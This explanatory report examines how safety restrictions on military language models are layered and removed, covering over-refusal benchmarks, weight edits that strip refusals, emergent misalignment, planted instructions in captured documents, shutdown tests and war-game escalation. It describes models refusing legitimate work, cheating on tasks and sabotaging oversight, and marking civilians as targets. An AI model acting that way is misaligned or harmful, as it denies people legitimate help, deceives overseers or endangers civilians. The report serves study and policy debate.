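# Removing Safety Restrictions from Military AI, and Independent Oversight of Defence AI

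## The layers of restriction on a military AI model

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and can answer questions, write documents or carry out tasks on a computer. Private companies build most of them for the public and also sell them, sometimes altered, to armed forces. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order gives an unusually detailed public account of how a military customer takes delivery of such a model. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) runs its own platform for commercial models, GenAI.mil, which more than 1.7 million of its personnel have used, by the department's count in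 NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*.

Military AI models are subject to at least five sets of restrictions, which differ in who sets them, who can lift them, and whether anyone would notice if they were lifted. For example, a commercial chatbot declines some requests, its maker forbids some uses in writing, and the law forbids others. People on all sides of the argument over removing these restrictions tend to speak of "guardrails" as if there were only one set.

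### The five layers

Safety training teaches a model to decline some requests and to behave honestly and controllably. Its effects are stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines on grounds of safety or policy. The supplier sets this layer, but anyone who holds the weights can weaken it. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) did so in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, using a military model that their employer, EdgeRunner AI, had built from an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights). They measured the average difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, then edited the weights to suppress that difference. Refusals on a set of questions written by US Army veterans fell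 from 96.7% to 29.0%. The answers of such a model do not show that it has been edited, but someone with both the original and edited files could compare them and see that they differ. A modified model is one whose safety training or filters have been reduced or removed for military use.

Runtime filters are separate software that blocks or flags a model's inputs or outputs while it is in use. The system's operator sets them and can switch them off without changing the model's weights. FitzGerald and colleagues count blank replies separately from refusals because they presume that a filter produced the blank, and filters are "much easier to change or remove" than trained behaviour. Any record of a filter's removal would be in the operator's own logs and configuration records, so the operator could probably avoid leaving one.

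The next layers are written. A usage policy sets out the supplier's rules on what customers may do with its model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, forbids weapons design and battlefield management. The supplier can waive its own policy, and Anthropic's allows for government contracts that tailor the limits to a customer's mission and legal authority. Unlike a change to a public policy, which anyone can find by comparing versions, a private exception may never become public. A policy also cannot itself block a prohibited use. Staff can warn, throttle or suspend a customer who breaks the rules, but only if they can see what the customer is doing. Anthropic's staff could not see what the Pentagon was doing, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

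The contract can make the supplier's policy binding or override it. An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the supplier's policy says. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy made this clause a standard demand. Both parties must agree to the contract and any change to it. The signed text is a record of the terms, but the public sees only what the supplier or customer releases. OpenAI released part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The released clause allows "all lawful purposes" and adds limits on surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

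Law and military rules bind the user, whatever the software permits. Congress passes statutes such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, and only Congress can repeal them. The Pentagon issues directives, notably Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, and can rewrite them itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that directive to be updated within 90 days. Changes to these laws and rules usually leave a public record, though the memorandum calls for a classified annex.

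The legal layer matters more when the contract defers to it, because a clause that permits whatever the law permits will permit more when the law loosens. OpenAI maintains that its contract holds the government to today's laws and policies even if they change. That may be right, but the sentence on autonomous weapons applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The next sentence cites the 2023 version of the directive, but it is not obvious that this prevents later changes in law or policy from affecting when the restriction applies.

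### Where the model runs

The supplier's power over a model after the sale depends largely on whose computers run it. OpenAI's agreement keeps the model in the cloud, and OpenAI runs and updates the safety stack, its name for the filters, monitoring and access controls around a deployed model. Cleared OpenAI engineers work alongside the government's staff. A supplier in this position can notice a pattern of misuse and tighten a filter the same day. It could also change how the system behaves without the customer's knowledge, which is what worries military customers.

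Claude reached the Pentagon by another route, with Anthropic supplying the model to the department or to a contractor. According to evidence that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found unrebutted, Anthropic could not then "access, alter, or shut down" the model or read the prompts. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train and deliver a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before they approve it for use. In its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) said that it can influence how the Pentagon's models operate only before deployment.

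According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, the appeals court heard a concern that the software might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", which Anthropic's lawyer disputed. The majority nonetheless held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" manipulation of Claude's design, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The two courts are closer on the technical point than they appear, because a supplier with no access after delivery could in principle still train a hidden restriction into the model before deployment. The customer would then have to find it by testing.

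A military that holds the weights can retrain or edit the model on its own closed network without the supplier seeing. But possession alone may not give it the right to do so. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) points out that the Pentagon needs intellectual-property rights from its contractors to modify and upgrade AI systems. Open-weight models mostly avoid this obstacle because their licences usually permit alteration.

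US policy addresses only one of these two kinds of unseen change. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that the armed forces depend on without the federal government's knowledge and approval. The clause does not require the government to tell a supplier, or anyone else outside government, when it modifies a model.

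### Government versions of commercial models

Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers, in June 2025. *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reports, citing a person familiar with the product, that the models could work in top-secret environments. Claude Gov differs from the public Claude in its training, filters and usage policy.

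On training, Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* promises models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and better understand intelligence and defence documents. Anthropic says they went through the same safety testing as its other models. The filters differ more than the training does. Public Claude has safeguards that can intervene during use. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot affect the model's behaviour. By January 2026, the policy terms for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout.

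Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* sets out how the company decides whether to relax its rules for a government agency. Anthropic considers whether the model suits the task, what the agency may legally do, how willing the agency is to keep talking with the company, what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes, and the "degree of independent and democratic oversight" of the agency. The page gives foreign intelligence analysis as its example of a permitted exception and keeps the ban on "malicious cyber operations". The Pentagon's terms nevertheless allowed offensive cyber operations, so public policies are a poor guide to what a particular agency has agreed with its supplier.

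OpenAI claims to have done better than other laboratories, which it says reduced their guardrails for national security work and then relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI competes with these laboratories, but its description fits what the California court found about Claude Gov's filters. It fits Claude Gov's training less well, because the model kept safety training of its own.

Readers can therefore learn very little about a model's restrictions from the label "government version". When the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to GenAI.mil at the end of August 2026, NOTUS noted that the announcement left open whether the limits in OpenAI's earlier agreement applied to ChatGPT Mil. Asked about targeting and weapons-related work, a Pentagon official described the platform's security certification but did not address those uses.

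### A bomb-disposal question

Suppose a soldier on a bomb-disposal team asks a model what sets off a certain type of device, in order to make one safe.

Safety training may lead the model to treat any detailed question about explosives as a request for help in building a bomb. It then refuses, or gives only generalities and advice to contact the authorities. The supplier chose this training months earlier, with other users in mind. If the model does answer, a runtime filter may still block the answer and return a blank. OpenAI decides what the filter blocks on models it hosts, while the monitor on Claude Gov would score the prompt and let it through.

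The usage policy does not clearly settle whether the soldier's request is allowed. Anthropic's public version forbids customers to develop, produce, design or test explosives, and the soldier is doing none of these things. But the weapons section has no exemptions for legitimate work, unlike the sections on hacking and surveillance, so bomb disposal depends on a sensible reading or on special terms for the government. A written policy also cannot stop the model from answering. At most, the supplier's staff could suspend the account later, if they could see its activity.

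Under an "any lawful use" contract, the supplier has no grounds to object, because bomb disposal is a lawful military task. One of the military's own rules might still limit where a soldier can ask about it. The tools on GenAI.mil are certified for controlled unclassified information, so a soldier whose question contains classified details has to use another network.

The soldier may thus have permission from the law, the contract and the policy, and still get no answer. Changing the contract does not help until somebody also retrains the model or relaxes the filter. But a person who wants to disarm a device uses much the same words as one who wants to build it, so removing the refusal for one also removes it for the other, unless access is controlled outside the model, for example by limiting who can log in.

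A milder version of the problem arose in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its staff's prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission, and the record contains no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

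### Kinds of system and kinds of oversight

The harm a wrong answer can do depends on how it is used. A decision-support system proposes or ranks options, such as targets, for a human to approve. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. In February 2026 Anthropic listed intelligence analysis, operational planning, simulation and cyber operations among the national security uses of Claude. Most of these are closer to decision support, so contract terms about autonomous weapons barely apply to them. OpenAI's assurance that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons rests partly on the argument that such a weapon would need the model on board, while the agreement covers only the cloud. That argument does not address a list of targets that a cloud model ranks and an officer approves within seconds.

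In this report, internal oversight is the work of the military's own testers, lawyers, inspectors and commanders. An independent reviewer is a body that examines military AI and is not appointed, paid or directed by anyone who builds, sells or uses the system. People often use "independent" more loosely. The California court's order mentions "independent evaluations" of each new Claude model by the cloud providers and the Pentagon. Those evaluations are independent of Anthropic, but the Pentagon is the user. OpenAI, the seller, says its cloud arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Both checks may be useful, but neither comes from an independent reviewer in this sense.

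### Main dates, July 2025 to June 2026

- July 2025: The Pentagon awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.
- Autumn 2025: In talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asks Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gives up most of them and keeps those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.
- December 2025: GenAI.mil opens with Google's Gemini.
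- January 9, 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms into the Pentagon's AI contracts.
- February 27, 2026: President Donald Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI reaches its agreement with the Pentagon the same day and announces added surveillance limits on March 2.
- March 3, 2026: Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars or limits the use of a supplier's products on security grounds.
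- May 2026: The Pentagon announces that it will deploy commercial models on classified networks, for uses that include support for warfighters' decisions.
- June 5, 2026: Trump signs NSPM-11, which replaces a Biden-era memorandum. It also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, in the reading of the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

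## How often models refuse legitimate military questions

Researchers call it over-refusal when a model declines a request it should have answered. Armed forces are more exposed to it than most customers, because their work routinely involves violence, weapons and terrorism, which commercial developers train models to treat carefully. Little is known about how often it happens in practice. The main public measurement comes from FitzGerald and colleagues, who found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered only 4.2% of a set of questions written by US Army veterans. That figure is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.2 answers soldiers' questions in ordinary use.

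### How the study worked

The veterans, one of whom had spent 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without AI help. Each question had to be realistic, of a fairly common kind, and one that current models would probably refuse. The last requirement greatly affects how the results should be interpreted.

Because 221 questions is a small set, the team had AI models write two larger ones. For the category set, an open-weight OpenAI model wrote 1,047 questions under 62 headings, such as "Geospatial Intelligence" and "Drone Swarm Coordination". For the variation set, three other models wrote new questions based on the veterans' questions and scored the results, and the team kept the best 1,500.

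The team tested 31 public models and three of its own military models on all three sets. Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, another model classified the reply as a refusal, a deflection (a vague answer or a change of subject) or a statement that the tested model lacked the information. The team separately counted blank replies, which runtime filters presumably caused.

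The team used the phrase search because a judge model working alone often marked full answers as refusals. The violent content set off the judge's own safety training. With the search in place, three judge models agreed on at least 98.6% of replies. They could still make the same mistakes, and the team had not yet compared their labels with human ones. A vague reply that contained none of the phrases would also have counted as an answer, and the score does not measure whether answers were correct.

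### Results

On the veterans' questions, answer rates ranged from 66.7% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, one of OpenAI's small models. Only three of the 31 public models answered more than half, and the median was 28.5%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, at 98.2%. The supplier seems to matter more than model size. None of the ten models from OpenAI and Amazon answered more than 12.5%, while Google's small Gemma 3 4B answered 38.3%.

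Claude Opus 4.5 answered 39.2% of the questions, refused 45.1% and deflected most of the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 46.6% and returned a blank response to another 12.8%. If a military host switched off the filter and Sonnet 4.5 then answered all the questions it had left blank, its answer rate would rise to 59.4%.

Military training alone did not reduce refusals in EdgeRunner 20B, the company's own model. It answered 3.0% of the veterans' questions, the same as the OpenAI model the company built it from. The company's EdgeRunner Medium answered 63.7%, but the company built it from a model by the French company Mistral, and the team gives no score for that model. The high rate may come more from the Mistral model than from military training.

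A model's score can also change drastically with the set of questions, as these answer rates show:

| Model | Veterans' set (221) | Category set (1,047) | Variation set (1,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 67.1% | 86.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 13.9% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2% | 6.4% | 53.7% |
| Command R+ | 17.5% | 56.7% | 69.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
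| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 15.9% |

A buyer relying on the veterans' set would much prefer Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning to Command R+, from the Canadian company Cohere, but one relying on the category set would prefer Command R+ by an even wider margin. The category set is the least trustworthy of the three. The model that wrote it invented many of its technical terms, and some of its questions have no answer, such as one about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment that never names the carrier. FitzGerald and colleagues concede that the set is often unrealistic but still recommend it as a rough proxy.

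Results on the variation set and the veterans' set have correlations above 0.9, so the two sets rank the models in much the same order, and that ranking looks fairly reliable. The percentages, however, depend heavily on who wrote the questions. Every model answered more of the variation set, and GPT-5.2 answered almost four times as much, perhaps because the models that wrote the variations softened them.

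### What the percentages mean

Chance is the smaller problem. If the 221 questions were a random sample of some larger pool, the usual 95% margin of error on a rate *p* would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{221}}$$

which comes to 6.6 percentage points either way at a rate of 50%, and about 2.6 points at GPT-5.2's 4.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 39.2% and 38.0%, are therefore effectively tied. The gap of more than 60 points between DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.2 is far too large to be luck.

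The veterans picked questions that models were likely to refuse, so the questions are not a random sample, and no margin of error corrects for that. Suppose that GPT-5.2 refuses 95.2% of questions like these, as it did in the test, and answers everything else. If 1% of soldiers' questions are of this kind, the model refuses about 1% of what they ask. If 20% are, it refuses 19%. FitzGerald and colleagues insist that every question is legitimate and typical of what soldiers commonly ask. They may well be right, but there seems to be no public estimate of how large a share of soldiers' questions are like these. Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that more than 2 million people used GenAI.mil in a single week, but a count of users does not show what they asked.

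*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) got nearly the opposite result with questions checked by hand to keep violence out, so that violent keywords would not set off refusals. It tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US military texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. A typical question asks when an attack that will kill civilians may go ahead. GPT-5 Mini chose the right option 94.3% of the time, whereas it answered 3.5% of the questions in the veterans' set.

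Both numbers can be correct because they measure responses to different tasks. A model may explain the rule of proportionality but refuse to explain how a detonator works. Refusals were rare in the multiple-choice test, but Johns and colleagues argue that even a few matter because they tend to involve serious subjects, such as the treatment of detainees or the criteria for opening fire. Words like "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to trigger some of them. The team also counted any reply that did not match one of the lettered options as a refusal, so some of the recorded refusals may be badly formatted answers.

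The veterans' study also calls for some caution because it was written by employees of EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models. Its last listed author is Tyler Saltsman, whom DefenseScoop identifies as the company's founder. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) had already announced that the company was preparing tests of this kind, along with methods to improve its models' results. The later study concludes that armed forces need models designed for them from the ground up, a conclusion that serves the company's commercial interests. However, the team also published a very poor score for the company's own flagship model, which suggests that the study is more than marketing.

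Outsiders cannot check much of this, including whether the 221 questions are as innocent as the paper says. The company keeps the veterans' questions private on national security grounds, though it offers audits of its military test data to US service members and civil servants. The paper says in one place that the category set is public and in another that it is available on request.

When the team removed most of the refusals from its own model, scores on other military tasks fell by a relative 2% on average. The team did not measure what harm the additional answers could do, for instance if someone outside the armed forces got hold of the model. The study shows that many models refuse this kind of question, but the team did not measure how much a refusal harms a soldier. The case for removing refusals rests on the claim that this harm is serious.

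### Newer models

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are no longer their makers' latest models, and nobody appears to have published results for the newer ones on the veterans' set. The closest recent evidence is *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (November 2026), by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. Vals AI asked models to mark targets in pictures rather than answer questions. For the main test, it built a fictional battlefield set in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, journalists and medics, and took images from almost 200 camera positions. It also used real satellite images of Minab, in Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex.

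Refusals were "uncommon", and no runtime filter ever blocked a request, but suppliers differed widely. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target 71% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 36%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only 6%. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half the models identified targets as soon as they were asked. These accounts are hard to reconcile with "uncommon" refusals unless a model can also refuse by returning a picture with nothing marked. A model that marked nothing may instead have seen no target, and the published percentages do not separate the two cases. As in the veterans' test, OpenAI's model was much less forthcoming than Anthropic's.

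The same experiment suggests what the veterans' study leaves out. The models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers, and many marked the school in Minab, where a US strike had killed more than 150 civilians in February 2026. A test that counted only refusals would have scored each of those replies as a success. Vals AI did not specifically evaluate accuracy or compliance with the law of armed conflict. It also did not test the models in real US military workflows or ask them to decide on a strike, which it says they typically refuse to do.

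Vals AI wants developers to add safeguards, while FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner want fewer. They disagree less than it seems, because Vals AI worries mainly about non-state armed groups using the models, and the EdgeRunner team is thinking of soldiers. But both teams tested public models, which soldiers and armed groups can both use.

Public models may also be getting stricter. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) announced new filters that block requests related to weapons development, after the company had caught people misusing Claude for that purpose. Anthropic expects the filters to be imperfect. They did not stop Vals AI two months later, possibly because marking people in a photograph is not weapons development. But they could well block a soldier's innocent question about munitions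 on the public service, and scores from early 2026 would not reflect this.

### Government versions

Most Pentagon staff can use the special versions on GenAI.mil instead of the public service (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). None of the 31 public models in the veterans' test was a government version, so the most quoted refusal rates describe products that many soldiers no longer have to rely on.

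Suppliers say that their government versions refuse less. Anthropic promised this for classified material when it launched Claude Gov. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the government, went further and described Claude Gov as "less prone to refuse" requests that Anthropic would prohibit for civilians, including help with military operations and threat analysis. Anthropic gave no figures in either place. It also told the court that the Pentagon had never raised any issue with its use of Claude and that its government customers had given only positive feedback. This testimony is not neutral, because Anthropic was trying to show that the Pentagon had been a satisfied customer. Refusals may also go unreported if soldiers rephrase the question or give up.

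Through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, obtained a Pentagon contract document that asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract does not contain it, and the Pentagon calls the document a draft. However, the information request had excluded drafts, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Whether or not this version was signed, the Pentagon asked for such a model, so someone there evidently considered refusals a problem. That is consistent with the low answer rates of OpenAI's public models, but the phrase does not specify a refusal rate that could be tested.

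Accounts from military users are scarce. *Pentagon unveils new GenAI platform* (Patrice, 2025) describes an exchange from GenAI.mil that a Reddit user posted in December 2025. Someone asked the Pentagon's version of Gemini about a hypothetical strike on a boat, and the model answered that the strike was illegal. One exchange is weak evidence, and models rarely refuse questions about the law anyway. A better test would be to put the veterans' 221 questions to Claude Gov, ChatGPT Mil and the Pentagon's Gemini. The Pentagon is well placed to arrange that, but if it has done so, it has not published the results.

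## What else changes when safety training is removed

Besides producing refusals, safety training may teach a model to admit when it is unsure, to ignore hostile instructions hidden in a document, to stop when an operator says so, and to show restraint when it advises on the use of force. An armed force that wants fewer refusals presumably wants to keep these other behaviours. Whether it can has been tested fairly well for factual accuracy, poorly for hidden instructions and shutdown, and hardly at all for advice on force.

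The studies are hard to compare because "without safety training" can mean several things. Some researchers edit a finished model to suppress its refusals, as FitzGerald and colleagues did. A developer can also train a "helpful-only" model to answer every request. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it lacks training in following instructions as well as in refusing them. An armed force might well use an edited or helpful-only model, but it seems very unlikely to give its officers a base model.

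### Bad training on one subject

Retraining a model on one narrow subject can change its behaviour on many others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The experiment added bad training to a model that already had safety training, so on its own it does not show what happens when safety training is missing.

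Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested that directly in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that training on wrong advice has the same effect as training on bad code. After training on incorrect car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. The team then repeated the training on a helpful-only GPT-4o. Before this training, the helpful-only model scored 7% for misalignment on 44 test questions because of a few narrow failings, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it showed no general malice. Afterwards, it was about as misaligned as the safety-trained version was after the same training.

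This is some of the best evidence for people who want refusals removed. A model that never learned to refuse did not become malicious as a result, and safety training did little to protect the model that had it.

The result was different with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and a grader rewards some of them. Wang and colleagues rewarded two versions of a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, and the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suspect that the starting model's behaviour matters more when the model learns from its own output. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour a model already produces, and that safety training makes harmful behaviour rare. In one of its experiments, two base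 models learned harmful behaviour that safety-trained models of the same size mostly did not. But the direction of the effect depended on the design of the training environment, and base models are a poor stand-in for a model that has lost only its refusals.

Removing safety training may therefore be less risky than the training that follows it. A military would have less protection against its own mistakes if it removed a model's refusals and then trained the model further with a grader that sometimes rewards the wrong thing.

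Work published in 2026 suggests that emergent misalignment is both more fragile and harder to rule out than it had seemed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven, since a retrained model may answer some test questions badly and others normally. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on minor features of the training data. The proposed cure is further training on harmless examples, and Wang's team had fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code with 200 of them. *An Emergent Mirage* also recorded an almost immediate recovery at first, but traced it largely to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, the models could be repeatedly misaligned and realigned.

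A model can also seem fixed when it is not. One common fix is to tell the model during training that the bad behaviour was requested, in the hope that it will not carry over to other situations. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained this way still misbehaved under some innocent instructions, especially ones that encouraged them to be politically incorrect, while models trained on secure code did not. A staff officer might well tell a model to be blunt, and a tester who never tried that instruction could miss the problem.

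*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) criticises the usual practice of scoring these experiments with a single misalignment rate, because that rate can hide which behaviours changed and can count a loss of ability as misalignment. All four of these follow-ups test the effects of narrow retraining, not the effects of removing refusals.

### Accuracy and honesty

The clearest before-and-after results come from edited models. FitzGerald and colleagues edited their military model, EdgeRunner 20B, to different degrees and retested it each time. The version that lost only 2% on military tasks lost 13% on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether a model picks true answers over popular misconceptions about subjects such as health, law and politics.

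The falls in the table are relative to the unedited model's score.

| Veterans' questions answered | Change in military task score | Change in TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (unedited) | – | – |
| 29.6% | +0.3% | −6.9% |
| 50.2% | −1.1% | −10.7% |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −13.0% |
| 79.6% | −4.8% | −13.9% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −15.8% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −17.3% |

TruthfulQA scores fell well before military scores did. A buyer who tested only military knowledge would have seen no harm in the version that answered 29.6% of the questions, and little in the one that answered half. An average can also obscure large drops in particular subjects. In the version that answered 79.6%, the score on one set of combat medicine questions was unaffected, while the score on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft fell by 16.2%. The team examined some of the new errors by hand and found no major pattern.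 The model reasoned at the same length as before but was wrong more often.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) found much the same trade-off in courts, which also deal with violence. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses language models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries, and some of them sometimes refuse to process rulings that describe sexual or violent crimes. The study tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B before and after editing. On 5,200 prompts built from the court's rulings, refusals fell from 6.8% to zero. Translation quality and general knowledge hardly changed, but the model's TruthfulQA score fell by 7.1 points from 71.5, or about 10%. The edited model also complied with 55.5% of the prompts in a test of genuinely harmful requests, up from 14.5%.

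Two teams saw the same pattern in different models, but both used the same editing software, which may partly explain the result. The damage also depends on the edit. When FitzGerald and colleagues tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 12B that someone else had edited, it had lost an average of 12.3% on general tasks.

*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that overactive safety training can also make a model less truthful by omission, because it suppresses accurate information. In the Swiss experiment, for example, a judge model marked 12.3% of the original Llama's summaries as leaving out or softening sensitive details, but only 3.7% of the edited model's. The measure is rough, since summaries always leave things out and the two versions wrote at different lengths. But Wuhrmann and colleagues also read some of the summaries and found cases where only the edited model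 had kept crucial details of the offence. In an intelligence summary of an atrocity, such omissions could matter more than a few points on TruthfulQA.

Neither experiment tested whether a model indicates when it lacks the knowledge to answer. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) came closer to testing this. "Abliteration" is the usual name for editing refusals out of a model. The study compared original and edited versions of two models, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Each version was given the same briefings on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and predicted whether their shares would rise or fall over the next week. Over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each prediction, the four versions made 21,600 predictions in total. The original models never refused the task, so any difference between versions was a side effect of the edit.

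The edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. None of the models, original or edited, predicted better than a coin flip. When prompted to criticise their own decisions, both edited models used fewer words of doubt than the originals. Gemma's rate fell from 3.7 per 100 words to 2.7, and Qwen's from 3.5 to 1.3. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's stated confidence rose by 0.109, while Gemma's fell by 0.008, a tiny but statistically significant change.

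The optimism result is the firmest, because Fafuła registered that prediction before collecting the data but drew up the list of doubt words afterwards. An earlier pilot gave misleading results because of mismatched software, and a faulty file supplied with the edited Gemma forced a rerun of part of the main study. Writing about share prices in Polish is also very different from estimating enemy strength, and the study covered only two models, both edited with one person's method. Still, an analyst who relies on a model to write "possibly" when the evidence is weak has reason to check whether the edited version still does.

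### Whether refusals have to go all at once

Editing a model's weights is a crude way to remove unwanted refusals, and there may be gentler ones. In the Swiss study, telling the model in one sentence that it was an assistant at the court halved refusals on a sample of the prompts, with no change to the weights. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. It therefore seems possible to build a model that answers legitimate questions without also answering dangerous ones.

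But that study compared finished models from different developers, and changing an existing model may be harder. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) retrained four models for safety, helpfulness or both, and those that improved on one generally got worse on the other. None ended up both safe and helpful. The models were much less capable than the best available, and the experiment used only one benchmark and one training method.

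It also found that safety training largely survived later training for helpfulness, although the helpfulness training may have been ineffective. The finding would fit EdgeRunner 20B, whose military training left its refusals almost unchanged. A military that retrains a model on its own documents should probably not assume that the retraining has either removed the safety training or left it intact.

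### Hidden instructions and shutdown

An enemy who expects a model to summarize captured documents could plant an instruction in one of them to leave a unit out of the summary. The model has to treat that instruction as part of the document, not as an order. Safety training might help, because it teaches a model not to obey every request. A helpful-only model, which learned to follow whatever instructions it reads, might be easier to fool.

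That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Those trained to prefer harmless answers did better than those trained to prefer helpful ones on adversarial tests that penalised answers that looked helpful but were misleading or poor. The tests did not involve hidden instructions, and reward models do not carry out tasks, so the result is only a reason to test the idea directly.

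Acceptance of shutdown is not much better studied. *ShutdownMod* (2026) adapts ordinary software-engineering tasks to test whether seven models stop working when told to and ignore forged requests to stop. Both abilities matter to a military, since an enemy could easily disable a system that obeyed forged orders. But the tests do not detect a model that manipulates its operator into never sending the order. They also cover only goals that the user sets, so they might miss a model that resists because of something it picked up in training. The published discussion calls for tests on deliberately misaligned models but reports no comparison of models with and without safety training.

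Wang and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks showed no broad misalignment, but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. This suggests that general tests may not be enough, because a military tester who asked only general questions about values could have passed these models.

### War games

War games are the main source of evidence on how language models advise on the use of force. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and influential set, run with models that are now long out of date. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed a fictional nation for 14 turns, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Five models played each of three scenarios ten times. One scenario began peacefully,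 one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack.

The team grouped actions into six levels of severity and gave each a score of

$$2^x - 4$$

where *x* runs from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for a nuclear attack. A nuclear attack therefore scores 60, slightly more than two violent attacks without nuclear weapons. All five models escalated at first, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the course of a game.

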